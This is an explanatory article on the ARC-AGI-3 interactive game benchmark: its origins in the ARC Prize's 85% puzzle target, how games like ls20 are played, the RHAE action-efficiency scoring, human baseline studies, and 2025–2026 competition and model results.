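# ARC-AGI-3: the interactive game benchmark that followed the ARC Prize's 85% target

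## The 85% target on static puzzles, and why the Foundation moved to games

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems, made up of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must work out by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit founded by Mike Knoop and François Chollet, previewed it in July 2025 and released it in March 2026. The Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that, at release, people could finish every game and leading AI systems scored below 1%.

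The two earlier benchmarks in the series, ARC-AGI-1 from 2019 and ARC-AGI-2 from March 2025, are collections of static puzzles, scored by the percentage solved. From 2024 the Foundation offered a grand prize for a program that could solve 85% of a hidden set. For two years no entry came close. Four teams passed 85% in late 2026, but by then the Foundation had already moved on to games.

### A puzzle in the old format

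A static puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output. The solver has to find the rule that turns every input into its output, then apply it to a new input. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle usually has three pairs, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten possible colours, and the solver gets two attempts at the answer. A program typically receives the colours as numbers. In the miniature example below, 0 is an empty cell, 3 is green and 6 is magenta.

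```
          input      output
pair 1    0 3 0      0 0 0
          0 0 0      0 0 0
          0 0 0      0 3 0

pair 2    6 0 0      0 0 0
          0 0 0      6 0 0
          3 0 0      3 0 0

test      3 0 6        ?
          0 0 0
          0 0 3
```

Pair 1 fits at least two rules: the green cell falls to the floor, or the whole grid turns upside down. Pair 2 excludes the second rule because the magenta cell drops and lands on the green one. So in the test grid, the left green cell falls to the bottom row, and the magenta cell stops in the middle row, on top of the other green cell.

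This takes no schooling, but the solver must understand coloured cells as objects that stay the same when they move and cannot pass through one another. Psychologists call such notions Core Knowledge. They include objects, simple geometry and small whole numbers, and children acquire them before about the age of four. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, the Foundation's account of its own method, gives fairness as a main reason for requiring nothing beyond Core Knowledge. A test in English, for example, would favour whoever had read the most English.

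### Learning as the thing to measure

The format comes from an argument Chollet made in 2019. He held that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by building knowledge of the task into the system or by training on enormous amounts of data. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". If two systems end up equally good at a task, the more intelligent one is the one that began with less knowledge of it and needed less experience of it. The achievement counts for more the less the task resembles anything the system has encountered before.

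The Foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that could acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this standard, the popular definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work fails, because it is based on skills without considering how efficiently the system acquires them.

The percentage of puzzles solved measures efficiency only indirectly. The reasoning is that if every puzzle follows its own logic and comes with three examples, a system that solves it must have learned the rule on the spot. That inference holds only while the puzzles are unfamiliar.

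### Where the number 85 came from

To win the 2024 grand prize of $600,000, a team had to submit a program to Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, and publish its code. The program had to solve 85 of 100 unpublished ARC-AGI-1 puzzles within twelve hours on a single graphics processor, which cost roughly $10. It had no internet access, which ruled out every commercial model that runs on its maker's servers.

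Critics immediately objected to the limits. A day after the launch, ARC Prize (2024) replied that the internet ban reduced cheating and that the computing cap was mainly meant to target efficiency, since a program that tries everything is not learning in Chollet's sense. Chollet and colleagues later estimated that a search could reach 85% by writing, running and debugging about 100 million candidate programs per puzzle, at a computing cost of several million dollars. A score therefore means little unless the computing budget is also known.

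At launch, the organisers equated 85% with average human performance on the public evaluation set, the harder half of the published puzzles. They withdrew the claim in the same update after a reader pointed out that the literature covered only the easier training set. They said they had considered a target of 95 to 100%, and conceded that the choice of 85% was "somewhat arbitrary". They settled on it because of the existing literature, and because it was high enough to count the benchmark as solved and low enough to allow for the benchmark's imperfections. Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, connects the number with a 2021 New York University study in which online workers solved about 84% of a sample of 40 training puzzles.

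Three months after the launch, *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) provided better figures for human performance. The study recruited 1,729 people online and spread all 800 public puzzles among them, with three attempts at each. They averaged 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the evaluation set. With the two attempts the benchmark allows, the evaluation average falls to 60.2%. About a quarter of the evaluation group dropped out early, but even if they had solved every puzzle they skipped, the average would have been only 68.9%.

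The 85% target was never a settled measure of "human level". It was well above the average online worker's score but well below what able people can achieve. Of the 800 puzzles, 790 were each solved by at least one person, and the first two people to try the hidden set scored 97% and 98%. The comparison is a little loose because LeGris and colleagues did not test the hidden puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the 85% target and its ambiguity. The Foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and calls the set fully solvable by humans. A LessWrong forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, estimates that a typical person scores closer to 50%. It attributes part of the gap to a selection effect. If a puzzle qualifies once two testers have solved it, some puzzles that only one person in nine could solve will be included by chance.

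### The mark from 2024 to 2026

The best eligible entry in 2024, from the ARChitects, solved 53.5% of the hidden puzzles, up from a previous best of 33%. Another team, MindsAI, reached 55.5% but forfeited any prize by keeping its code private. Both teams used test-time training, in which a program briefly retrains its model on each new puzzle's example pairs before answering.

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced a "breakthrough high score" by o3, an OpenAI model that generates long chains of reasoning before it answers. The model had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1, but on a separate leaderboard outside the competition, which permits internet access and far more computing and uses a different hidden set of puzzles. OpenAI had also not released the model for others to run. In June, the organisers had promised that if someone beat the benchmark privately, the prize would stay open until somebody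 reproduced the work in public.

The Foundation considered o3 real progress. Years of making language models larger had barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1, and they rose only with models that reason while answering. ARC-AGI-2, released three months later, kept the grids but required longer chains of inference. People need about five minutes to solve one of its puzzles, compared with half a minute for one from ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes the new prize, $700,000 for a system that scores at least 85% on the hidden set while running offline on four graphics processors.

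The top score in the 2025 competition was 24.03%, from an NVIDIA team that trained a small model on synthetic puzzles. Systems outside the competition's limits scored higher. In its December results post, ARC Prize (2025) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% and a system built by the company Poetiq around Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 54%, for about $30 a puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reported that autumn that Poetiq's results suggested ARC-AGI-1 was "effectively solved".

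The December 2025 post also forecast that, for static puzzles, closing the remaining gap in accuracy would be mainly an engineering problem, while closing the gap in efficiency would still need new science. The accuracy forecast held up. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the results of 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, led with 91.25%, nearly four times the previous year's best. The teams passed 85% within the competition's limits on computing, and all the winning programs run offline and have open code. Passing 85% is more informative than winning the grand prize, which would have gone to the top score anyway because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* rules made 2026 the benchmark's final year on Kaggle.

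Whether it also closed the efficiency gap depends on whether practice before the test counts. Kaggle limits the computing a program may use during the test, but not how many similar puzzles its model has practised beforehand. Chollet's definition treats that practice as experience, which counts when measuring efficiency.

These results cannot have prompted ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation previewed the games in July 2025, during a competition whose winner scored 24%. In the weeks before the 2025 winners were named, ARC Prize's homepage advertised the preview beside the open $700,000 prize. The December post described six months of full-time work on the new benchmark. The Foundation released it in March 2026, about eight months before anyone passed 85% in competition. The o3 result came earlier, but the Foundation first responded to it with a harder set of static puzzles rather than games.

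### Practising for a test nobody has seen

A hidden test set prevents a system from memorising the answers. It does not prevent practice on the *type* of question, and the Foundation's first argument against static puzzles is that reasoning models have made such practice cheap. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the loop:

1. A developer asks a model to invent new puzzles in the ARC format.
2. The model tries to solve them.
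3. A program checks the answers, which is easy, because a grid is either right or wrong.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and starts again.

After millions of rounds, the practice puzzles cover the space so densely that almost any hidden puzzle is similar to one the model has already worked through. The model then has little left to learn at test time, and that learning was the only thing the benchmark was meant to measure. This argument also assumes that the hidden puzzles resemble the published ones, and the Foundation thinks the two sets were too similar in ARC-AGI-1 and 2.

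Milder versions of this were common in 2024. Entrants could use a public collection of 400,000 synthetic ARC-like puzzles, and Mitchell described how MindsAI generated variations on the training set because its 400 puzzles were too few to train a large network. She cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, and hoped the organisers would keep changing the hidden puzzles.

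The Foundation's direct evidence is one line in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. During testing, the Foundation gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or saying which colour each number stood for. The model still wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct ARC colours, so it must have learned the convention in training.

That is good evidence that ARC material was in the training data and that the model recognised the format. It is weak evidence that anyone ran the loop, because the public puzzles had been online since 2019, along with a great deal of code and commentary, and a model could have learned the colour code from ordinary web text. The line also doesn't show how many points the familiarity was worth. In December 2025, the Foundation said it could not tell whether the overfitting was incidental or intentional, and that it was "not precisely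 sure how much" the overfitting helped.

In 2024 the Foundation treated a result as suspect if the scores on public and semi-private puzzles differed by more than ten points. That check catches a system that has memorised the public puzzles, but it may miss one that has practised the format, since practice should raise both scores together. The Foundation now recommends building hidden sets from puzzles that differ in kind from anything published, which would be a better test. The advice applies to games as well. A program can check whether a player has won as easily as it can check a grid, so a developer could also generate millions of practice games.

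The second argument for leaving static puzzles would apply even if no model had ever trained on them. A static puzzle gives the solver all the evidence at the start and states the task. In the falling-cells example, the solver cannot ask for a third pair or drop a cell to see where it lands, and it never has to work out what counts as success. The old format was designed around only one of the four abilities that *ARC-AGI-3* sets out to test, which is building a model of how something works from observations. The other three are exploring to obtain those observations, deciding what to aim for, and planning actions that may need correcting partway through. They all require a setting that responds to the player's actions.

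## What a player faces in an ARC-AGI-3 game, and what the 2025 preview showed

An ARC-AGI-3 game advances one move at a time. The player sees a frame, a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colours, and chooses an action. The next frame shows the result, sometimes after a short animation. Nothing moves while the player thinks, so quick reactions don't help.

Players have only a few kinds of action. ARC Prize's documentation assigns four keys to up, down, left and right, and a fifth to an action that varies by game, such as rotating an object. Some games also let the player click on a cell or undo the last move. The interface lists the actions that work in the current game, but not the cells that respond to a click. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) points out that a game with arrow keys offers four moves per turn, while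 a game with clicks offers 4,096.

The player gets "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals", according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The Foundation's prompt for AI models adds only that they are playing a game and that the goal is to win. When the player meets the unstated winning condition, the next level appears.

### Learning to play ls20

The games have four-character codes because a name could give players a hint. Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026) calls one of them "Locksmith", which suggests that there is something to unlock. The best-documented game is ls20, which had eight levels in the preview.

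A frame of ls20 looks like the floor plan of a maze, with a few small coloured shapes in it, a row of purple dots along the top and three red squares in a corner. When a newcomer presses an arrow key, one of the shapes moves, so that must be the player's piece. After a few more presses the row of dots is shorter, so the dots probably show how many moves remain. Using moves to get information that the first frame does not contain is called **exploration**.

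Then the piece passes over a certain object, and the symbol the player carries changes shape. A player who concludes that this object always changes the symbol has begun **modelling** and can now predict what a move will do.

A player who knows every rule of ls20 may still not know what counts as winning. Another object on the map bears a similar symbol, and the player has to guess that the two symbols should match and that the piece should then go to that object. The Foundation calls this **goal-setting**.

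The player must still **plan and execute** a route that passes over the transforming object until the symbols match, then reaches the target before the moves run out. If the moves run out, the level restarts. Level 2 adds pellets that restore moves, so the route may need a detour. From level 3 the colour has to match as well, and by level 8 the player can see only part of the map.

Exploration alone was not enough to finish ls20. Rudakov and colleagues built a program that records every frame it reaches and heads for the nearest move it has not yet tried, with no representation of a goal. Over five runs, it needed a median of 124 moves for level 1 and about 3,200 for level 2. It never finished level 3, although it could make up to 96,000 moves per game. Each new property of the symbol multiplies the number of distinct situations, and the program has no basis for ranking them.

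Planning may be easier than recognising what is on the screen. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, wrote partial solutions to two of the games by hand and found that even the hardest levels did not need sophisticated planning. About 80% of the code was for recognising what was on the screen. He also showed ChatGPT a frame of ls20. It made sensible guesses about the objects but mistook the three red squares for the buttons of a window. They probably stand for lives, since the first level gives the player three. When he showed it the frame after one more move, it reported changes that had not happened and missed some that had. This was an informal test of a mid-2025 model, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

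### What the designers count as new

The Foundation set up a small game studio to build the benchmark, and its rules require each game to be novel compared with both existing video games and the other games in the set. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a practical test for the second requirement. Two games are probably too similar if a single program can solve both and is no more than half as long as two separate programs, one for each game, combined.

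Suppose each solver is 200 lines long. A joint solver of 200 lines would disqualify the pair, but one of 300 lines would not, even though the two games would then share half their logic. The test is very lenient. If the separate solvers are already as short as possible, a joint solver cannot be shorter than the longer of the two, so it can be half their combined length only if both are the same length and one program is enough for both games. The test therefore catches only near-duplicates. The designers judge other similarities themselves, including any resemblance to existing video games.

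To keep the games fair to someone who has only Core Knowledge, designers also may not use letters, numbers, pictures of real objects or conventions such as green for "go". The "key" and "door" in descriptions of ls20 are the players' own words for abstract shapes. The row of purple dots does give an advantage to people who have played video games. Sawtell-Rickson remarked that he recognised it as a move counter without thinking, although anyone can work this out by watching the dots disappear.

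Each game has at least six levels and several mechanics, because the designers think it is a mistake to repeat one mechanic on ever larger boards. The first level is an easy tutorial that shows how the controls work. Later levels are difficult because the player must combine lessons from earlier ones. A person should be able to finish the whole game in about 20 minutes, and most games take only a few minutes.

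### The preview of July and August 2025

The Foundation released three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, in July 2025 and kept three more hidden for a competition. In ft09 the player clicks to reproduce a pattern, and in vc33 the player shifts volume between objects until each reaches a marked height. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), more than 1,200 people had played over 3,900 games by 19 August, and most of them won. Some kept practising until they found the shortest possible solutions. Players also asked for a way to take back a move, which is why the undo action exists.

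These people were volunteers playing on a website, outside any controlled study. Some may have played anonymously before logging in, so their recorded "first" attempt may not have been their first. ARC Prize therefore excluded the data from official scoring. Rudakov and colleagues give the initial result as 100% for people and 0% for leading AI models. Not every player solved the games, so the human figure can only mean that people were able to solve them.

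The competition offered $7,500 in prizes. Developers could practise on the public games, but the hidden ones decided the ranking. An entry had eight hours to play, with either one graphics card or up to $1,000 worth of calls to commercial models. Twelve teams entered, and ARC Prize tested eight of the entries. It published results for these seven:

| Entry | Approach | Levels completed | Actions | Score |
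|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Search guided by a small network | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Search using a map of frames | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Search using a map of frames | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random play with added rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
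| Play Zero Agent | Random play and a language model | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model, crashed often | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

StochasticGoose, from the AI lab Tufa Labs, starts by acting at random and records which actions change the frame. A small neural network learns from that record to estimate how likely each key and each of the 4,096 possible clicks is to change the frame. The program then favours the more likely actions but keeps some randomness. In vc33 it clicked almost 350 times without effect before it learned which cells respond. Tufa Labs' *ARC-AGI Challenge 3* explains that the program erases the record and the network whenever it reaches a new level, so it can't use what it learned earlier, even though the designers build later levels on earlier ones. It has no goal and keeps making moves that change the frame until one ends the level.

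Blind Squirrel, by Will Dick, builds a map of the game with frames as points and moves as links between them. It discards moves that change nothing or lead in a circle. Unlike StochasticGoose, it learns from winning. After completing a level, it works backwards through the map, labels each frame with its distance from the win, and trains a small network on those labels to rank its next moves.

### Many levels or few moves

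The score compares the number of actions a player takes on each completed level with the number people needed, so StochasticGoose completed 18 of the 25 hidden levels but scored only 12.58%. Fluxonian completed 5 levels and scored 8.04%, with less than a twentieth as many actions. Tomas Engine completed one level and scored 3.70%, slightly more than Explore It Till You Solve It, the entry by Rudakov's team, which completed 12. A player who completes one level of a nine-level game as efficiently as a person, and no levels in the other two games, also averages 3.70% over the three games.

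Fluxonian had the second-highest score, but Blind Squirrel took second place, probably because ARC Prize ranked entries by levels completed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* gave the objective as completing the most levels, and used the number of actions only to break ties. The same rules based prizes on "score" without defining the word. ARC Prize later said that it would use "score" only for performance relative to people, and count levels separately.

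Fluxonian's efficiency is not strong evidence of understanding either. Rudakov and colleagues let a random player make 4,000 moves in each hidden game, about as many as Fluxonian made in its eight hours. The random player completed six levels, one more than Fluxonian. Fluxonian played only once, so a difference of one level means little. But a language model that writes its own code should have done much better than a random player.

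### Making lucky wins rare

ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were "too friendly to random search". The clearest case is the hidden game as66. Rudakov and colleagues fixed a bug that had hurt their entry's performance in the competition, then ran the entry five more times. It completed all nine levels of as66 in every run and needed only about 40 moves for each of the first two levels.

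For the full benchmark, the Foundation therefore tests every game with automated random play. One check runs for up to 50,000 moves. A longer one runs for a million moves, during which random play must not win any level after the tutorial. A separate tool maps the situations a player can reach in a level and calculates, or at least bounds, the probability that random play will win. The Foundation allows at most one win in 10,000 attempts. The million-move check is about equally strict. If an attempt lasts 100 moves, a million moves make 10,000 attempts, so a level exactly at the limit would produce one win on average.

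A random player has a chance of exactly 1 in 355 of passing the first level of ls20, about 28 times that limit. The designers accept that a random player will sometimes get through a tutorial, so this is less of a lapse than it seems.

A systematic search can succeed even where a random player is unlikely to win. With 4,000 moves per game, the program by Rudakov and colleagues completed 19 levels across the six preview games, compared with nine for the random player. The benchmark guards against such searches mainly by counting actions, so a level that takes thousands of moves earns almost nothing. Tufa Labs' June 2026 entry took a very different approach, using a small language model that writes and runs code, and won a mid-competition prize from ARC Prize.

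### Public and hidden games

The released benchmark has 135 games in three sets. The 25 public games are for demonstration, and the Foundation chose them to be clear and fun. They include ARC Prize's *Task lp85*, one of the hidden games from the preview. The Foundation uses the 55 semi-private games to test commercial models. Each test carries a small risk of a leak because it sends frames from the games outside the Foundation. The other 55 games are fully private. The Foundation uses them only for the Kaggle competition and shares them with very few partners.

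ARC-AGI-3 has more than four hidden games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every hidden one. The hidden games are harder than the public ones for both people and AI. They combine more ideas, and their mechanics overlap little with those of the public games. The Foundation designed them this way to address the problem of practice on static puzzles, since training a model on a million variations of the public games won't prepare it for the hidden ones. Official results exclude the public games. To show how little a public score can mean, the Foundation released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

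In 2024 the Foundation could treat a large gap between public and semi-private scores as a sign of memorisation. A gap is harder to interpret with ARC-AGI-3 because the hidden games are more difficult than the public ones, so even a system that has not memorised the public games is expected to score lower on the hidden ones. Outsiders cannot inspect the hidden games to judge how much of the gap is due to difficulty.

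## What "human-level" means: counting actions against people

The Foundation counts the actions a player takes on each level and compares the count with that of people who were also new to the game. It calls the result Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE, pronounced "ray". Only moves that affect the game count as actions. An AI system can reason, run code or call tools between moves for any length of time.

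### The formula

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* describes the calculation in words. In symbols it is:

```
level score    S = (h / a)²,  but at most 1.15

game score     E = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + ... + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + ... + n),
                   but at most (1 + 2 + ... + k) / (1 + 2 + ... + n)

total score    RHAE = the mean of E over all games
```

Here *h* is the human baseline for the level and *a* is the number of actions the AI took. The game has *n* levels, and the AI finished the first *k*. An unfinished level scores 0. Each level is weighted by its number, so the first level, a tutorial that a player can sometimes pass by luck, counts least.

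Suppose a game has five levels, one fewer than the shortest real games:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the game scores 4.42/15, or 29.5%, although the agent finished four of the five levels. The agent lost a third of the available score by failing level 5. Most of the remaining loss comes from levels 2 and 4, where it used twice as many actions as people. The score is below the limit for finishing four levels, which is 10/15, or 66.7%, so the limit has no effect here.

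The designers score each level separately because levels differ in length. In vc33, level 1 takes fewer than five actions and level 6 takes about 50, so a single count for the whole game would mostly measure the long levels. The cap of 1.15 prevents one shortcut from dominating the overall score. Without it, an AI that found a two-action solution to a 20-action level would score 100 on that level instead of 1.15.

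The April 2026 version of *ARC-AGI-3* gives the maximum level score as 115% in its text, but its printed formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%. The current documentation agrees with the text, and *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the official scorer's formula with the cap applied after squaring. An AI therefore reaches the maximum with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer does not raise its score. In tests by Han and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on both bp35, with 521 actions against a baseline of 651, and m0r0, with 219 actions against a baseline of 1,107.

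*Witness* (2026) points out that the cap lets a fast level make up for a slow one, but never for an unfinished one. In the example game, an agent with the maximum score on the first four levels could take 59 actions on the last, where people took 50, and still score 100%. So ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* slightly overstates what a score of 100% means when it describes it as matching or beating the human baseline on every level.

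### The people behind the baseline

To replace the preview's informal data, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* promised a controlled study of more than 200 people. The eventual study, at a testing centre in San Francisco, had 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. (The post on the human data gives 458 participants.)

The participants were members of the public, and the Foundation did not select them for any skill. Each received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. Nobody told them how to play. They had one attempt at each game but could restart the current level. Staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them after 30. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The Foundation excluded a small number of people who had rushed through the games with little effort, apparently because they misunderstood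 the bonus.

According to the paper, ten people tried each game, and the released data include at least ten attempts at every public game. For each level, the Foundation ranks only the people who finished it by number of actions and uses the upper median as the baseline. With either four or five finishers, that is third place.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a stricter baseline at launch, the second-best result among ten first-time players. On 14 April 2026 the Foundation replaced this with the median and raised the cap on a level score from 1.00 to 1.15. It had found a level where a blind early choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a baseline close to the best result partly measured luck. The old cap also kept players who easily beat the baseline on every level but one from scoring 100%. The Foundation put the net effect of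 the changes at about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

ARC Prize revised 15 of the 25 public games in the same update. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) calculated that the combined baseline for those 15 games rose from 9,215 to 10,253 actions, or 11.3%. Both the new definition and the changes to the games may have contributed to the increase. Scores from before and after the update are not directly comparable, so *OPINE-World* (2026) leaves two older systems out of its main comparison.

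### What "humans score 100%" means

The Foundation kept a game only if at least two people, working independently, finished all its levels on their first attempt. "Humans score 100%" means that every game in the benchmark passed this test, not that a typical person finishes them all.

The data released for the 25 public games show a large gap between the two claims. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All 10 players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. The hidden games are harder, so their completion rates are probably lower.

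These people would not score 100% on RHAE either. For five of the public games, the data show how far all ten players got. A game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels finished, so those players could have averaged at most 67%, however few actions they used. That maximum ranges from 44% in ka59 to 100% in r11l.

Some people who failed could probably have succeeded with more patience. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, far less than the time allowed, and the $5 bonus gave people a reason to abandon a hard game and try another.

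### From an action count to human-level skill

The case for calling a score of 100% "human-level" has four steps:

1. Intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills.
2. The number of actions a player needs on first contact with a game measures that efficiency.
3. The human baseline represents how people perform.
4. Therefore, an AI that matches the baseline on games it has never seen acquires skills as efficiently as a person.

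*ARC-AGI-3* says efficiency can refer to data, time, computing or risk, then makes what it calls the "opinionated decision" to represent them all by the number of actions. The designers argue that counting actions allows a standard comparison between people and machines and penalises blind trial and error.

The action count leaves out both money and computing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that model's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while a person cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) notes that the scoring strongly favours systems that do a lot of computing before they move. A system that has written its own simulation of a game can try thousands of moves there without adding to its action count.

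But the simulation only helps if it is accurate, and the system has to learn the rules from real moves. The action count is therefore a reasonable measure of how much experience a system needed with a game, which is what matters in Chollet's definition of intelligence. It does not measure time, money or energy, though the Foundation's leaderboard shows cost separately.

An action count combines the moves a player uses to understand a game with the moves needed to finish it, and the designers want both in the score. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two kinds of moves. They asked people to think aloud while playing the public games and compared 144 successful games by 64 players with published records of AI systems.

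On average, people recognised a rule 91 actions after first triggering it, compared with 24 for language models with supporting software. After recognising all the main rules of a level, people needed another 95 actions to finish it, compared with 49 for the models. The gap in recognising rules is less certain, because people may understand a rule before they say so, and the researchers had told them that detailed commentary mattered more than speed. People also made 136 slips, such as clicking just outside a button, which add to the action count but have little to do with learning. AI made seven in 119 successful games.

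The count also has to start when the player first encounters the game. *Kepler* (2026) warns that its own scores on the public games are not first-exposure results, because its procedure scored a final replay. It argues that the actions spent on learning need to be reported separately.

The formula squares the ratio of human actions to AI actions, so an AI that finishes every level with twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. In *momom2's Shortform*, forum user momom2 objects that this punishes below-human play "for no reason" and makes the score most informative near human level. The designers reply that without squaring, an AI that took twice as many actions as people would still score 50%, so the score would distinguish less clearly between near-human play and much worse play.

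That is a reason for a steep penalty, though not for this exact one. The penalty also makes low scores hard to interpret. An agent that finished all five levels of the example game with 1.84 times the human number of actions would score 29.5%, the same as the agent that failed the last level. Readers also need the number of completed levels to tell the two agents apart.

The Foundation ends an official run when the AI has taken five times the human median number of actions on a level, since testing an expensive model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished at that pace would earn only 4%. But players have to finish the levels in order, so an AI that hits the limit on level 3 never reaches the later levels, which carry more weight and which it might have played well.

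Han and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with looser limits. They allowed 2,000 actions and 48 hours per game, instead of 12 hours per game and five times the baseline number of actions per level. The score on the public games rose from 47.3% to 51.7%. Because they changed both limits at once, we can't tell how much of the increase came from relaxing the action cutoff, but calling the cutoff's effect "negligible" may be too strong.

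People see the game on a screen, while the official test gives a model each frame as a grid of numbers. ARC Prize holds that people and AI received identical information. Critics reply that the same information can be much harder to use in one form than in another. Banwait gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in both forms. The model used at least 200 actions and failed when given numbers, but needed 12 to 24 when given a picture, against a human baseline of about ten. This was a single trial on one level.

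Han and colleagues ran their tests on all 25 public games. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score with number grids was 13.3%, and it scored 47.3% when they replaced the grids with images. They used different software from the Foundation's to run the model, which may explain part of the difference. In their full system, where the model can look up any earlier frame, number grids worked about as well as images. The main problem with number grids may therefore be their length. A grid takes up about 4,000 tokens (the units in which a model processes text) and an image only about 300, so a model with limited memory can keep far fewer past frames as grids.

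The Foundation replies that the format cannot be the limiting factor. With software from a team at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 while using the official interface. This shows that a model can play from numbers, but not that numbers and pictures are equally easy for a model without such help. The results from Han and colleagues suggest that they are not.

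The baseline is based only on people who finish a level, and on hard levels there may be very few of them. Only two people finished the last level of bp35, so the slower of the two sets the baseline for that level, which carries a fifth of the game's weight. The median limits the effect of one extraordinary result when many people finish a level, but not when only two do.

The baseline is more demanding than average human performance because it leaves out people who failed. The bonus may have made it less demanding, because it rewarded people for finishing games rather than for using fewer actions. Han and colleagues, by contrast, told their models to finish "with as few game actions as possible". In its own prompt, the Foundation tells a model only to win, so its official comparison is fairer in this respect.

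Participants in the think-aloud study used about 950 actions per finished game, while the baselines for the public games average 685. The two figures cover different mixes of games, and one is a mean while the other is based on sums of medians, but the gap suggests that the human standard depends on who plays and what researchers ask them to do.

With these corrections, an AI that scores 100% on the hidden games needed about as little experience of them as the median successful player, which is better than a typical person would do. Whether this amounts to human-level skill acquisition in general depends on how well small games represent the other things people learn. Even when GPT-6 Astra beat the baseline on 96% of levels, ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

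### From 85% of puzzles to 100% of human efficiency

The new score also changed the condition for the grand prize. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent that scores 100%, and the prize carries over to the next annual competition if nobody wins it.

This percentage cannot be compared with the old 85% mark. A program that scores 85% on static puzzles gets 15 in every 100 wrong, but an agent can complete every level of ARC-AGI-3 and still score 85% if it uses about 8.5% more actions than people throughout. Moving the mark from 85% to 100% therefore does not mean the task became 15 points harder.

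The new condition is also stricter because a 100% target leaves no room for flawed games, whereas the 85% target allowed for some flawed puzzles. Each game's score is capped at 100%, so an agent cannot make up for a loss in one game with a very good result in another. It has to finish every level of all 55 hidden games. Missing only the last level of one six-level game would limit its total to at most 99.5%. Participants in the human study played about nine games each, so none of them attempted anything comparable.

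## What is being tested, the model or the software around it: results from March to December 2026

A language model needs other software, which developers call a harness, to play a game. The harness shows the model each frame, keeps a record of earlier moves and passes the model's chosen action to the game. It can also let the model run code or search a log of past frames. The same model can score 0% on a game with one harness and nearly 100% with another, so an ARC-AGI-3 score measures the model and harness together.

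### The launch rule and the launch scores

When the Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, it excluded harnesses built for the task from its official scores. A designer who knows the games can write strategies into the harness, and the score then partly measures the designer's intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* makes the same objection to any system prepared for games of this kind, whether with special tools or by training on imitations. The Foundation wanted the official test to resemble a person's first visit to the testing centre, with no briefing and no tools.

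In practice, "no harness" meant a minimal harness that was the same for every model. Its prompt included a notice that the model's entire reply would carry over to the next turn, so the model could leave itself notes.

To support the rule, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. The Duke University harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. The Foundation concluded that a harness's success on games its designers have seen does not carry over to new ones.

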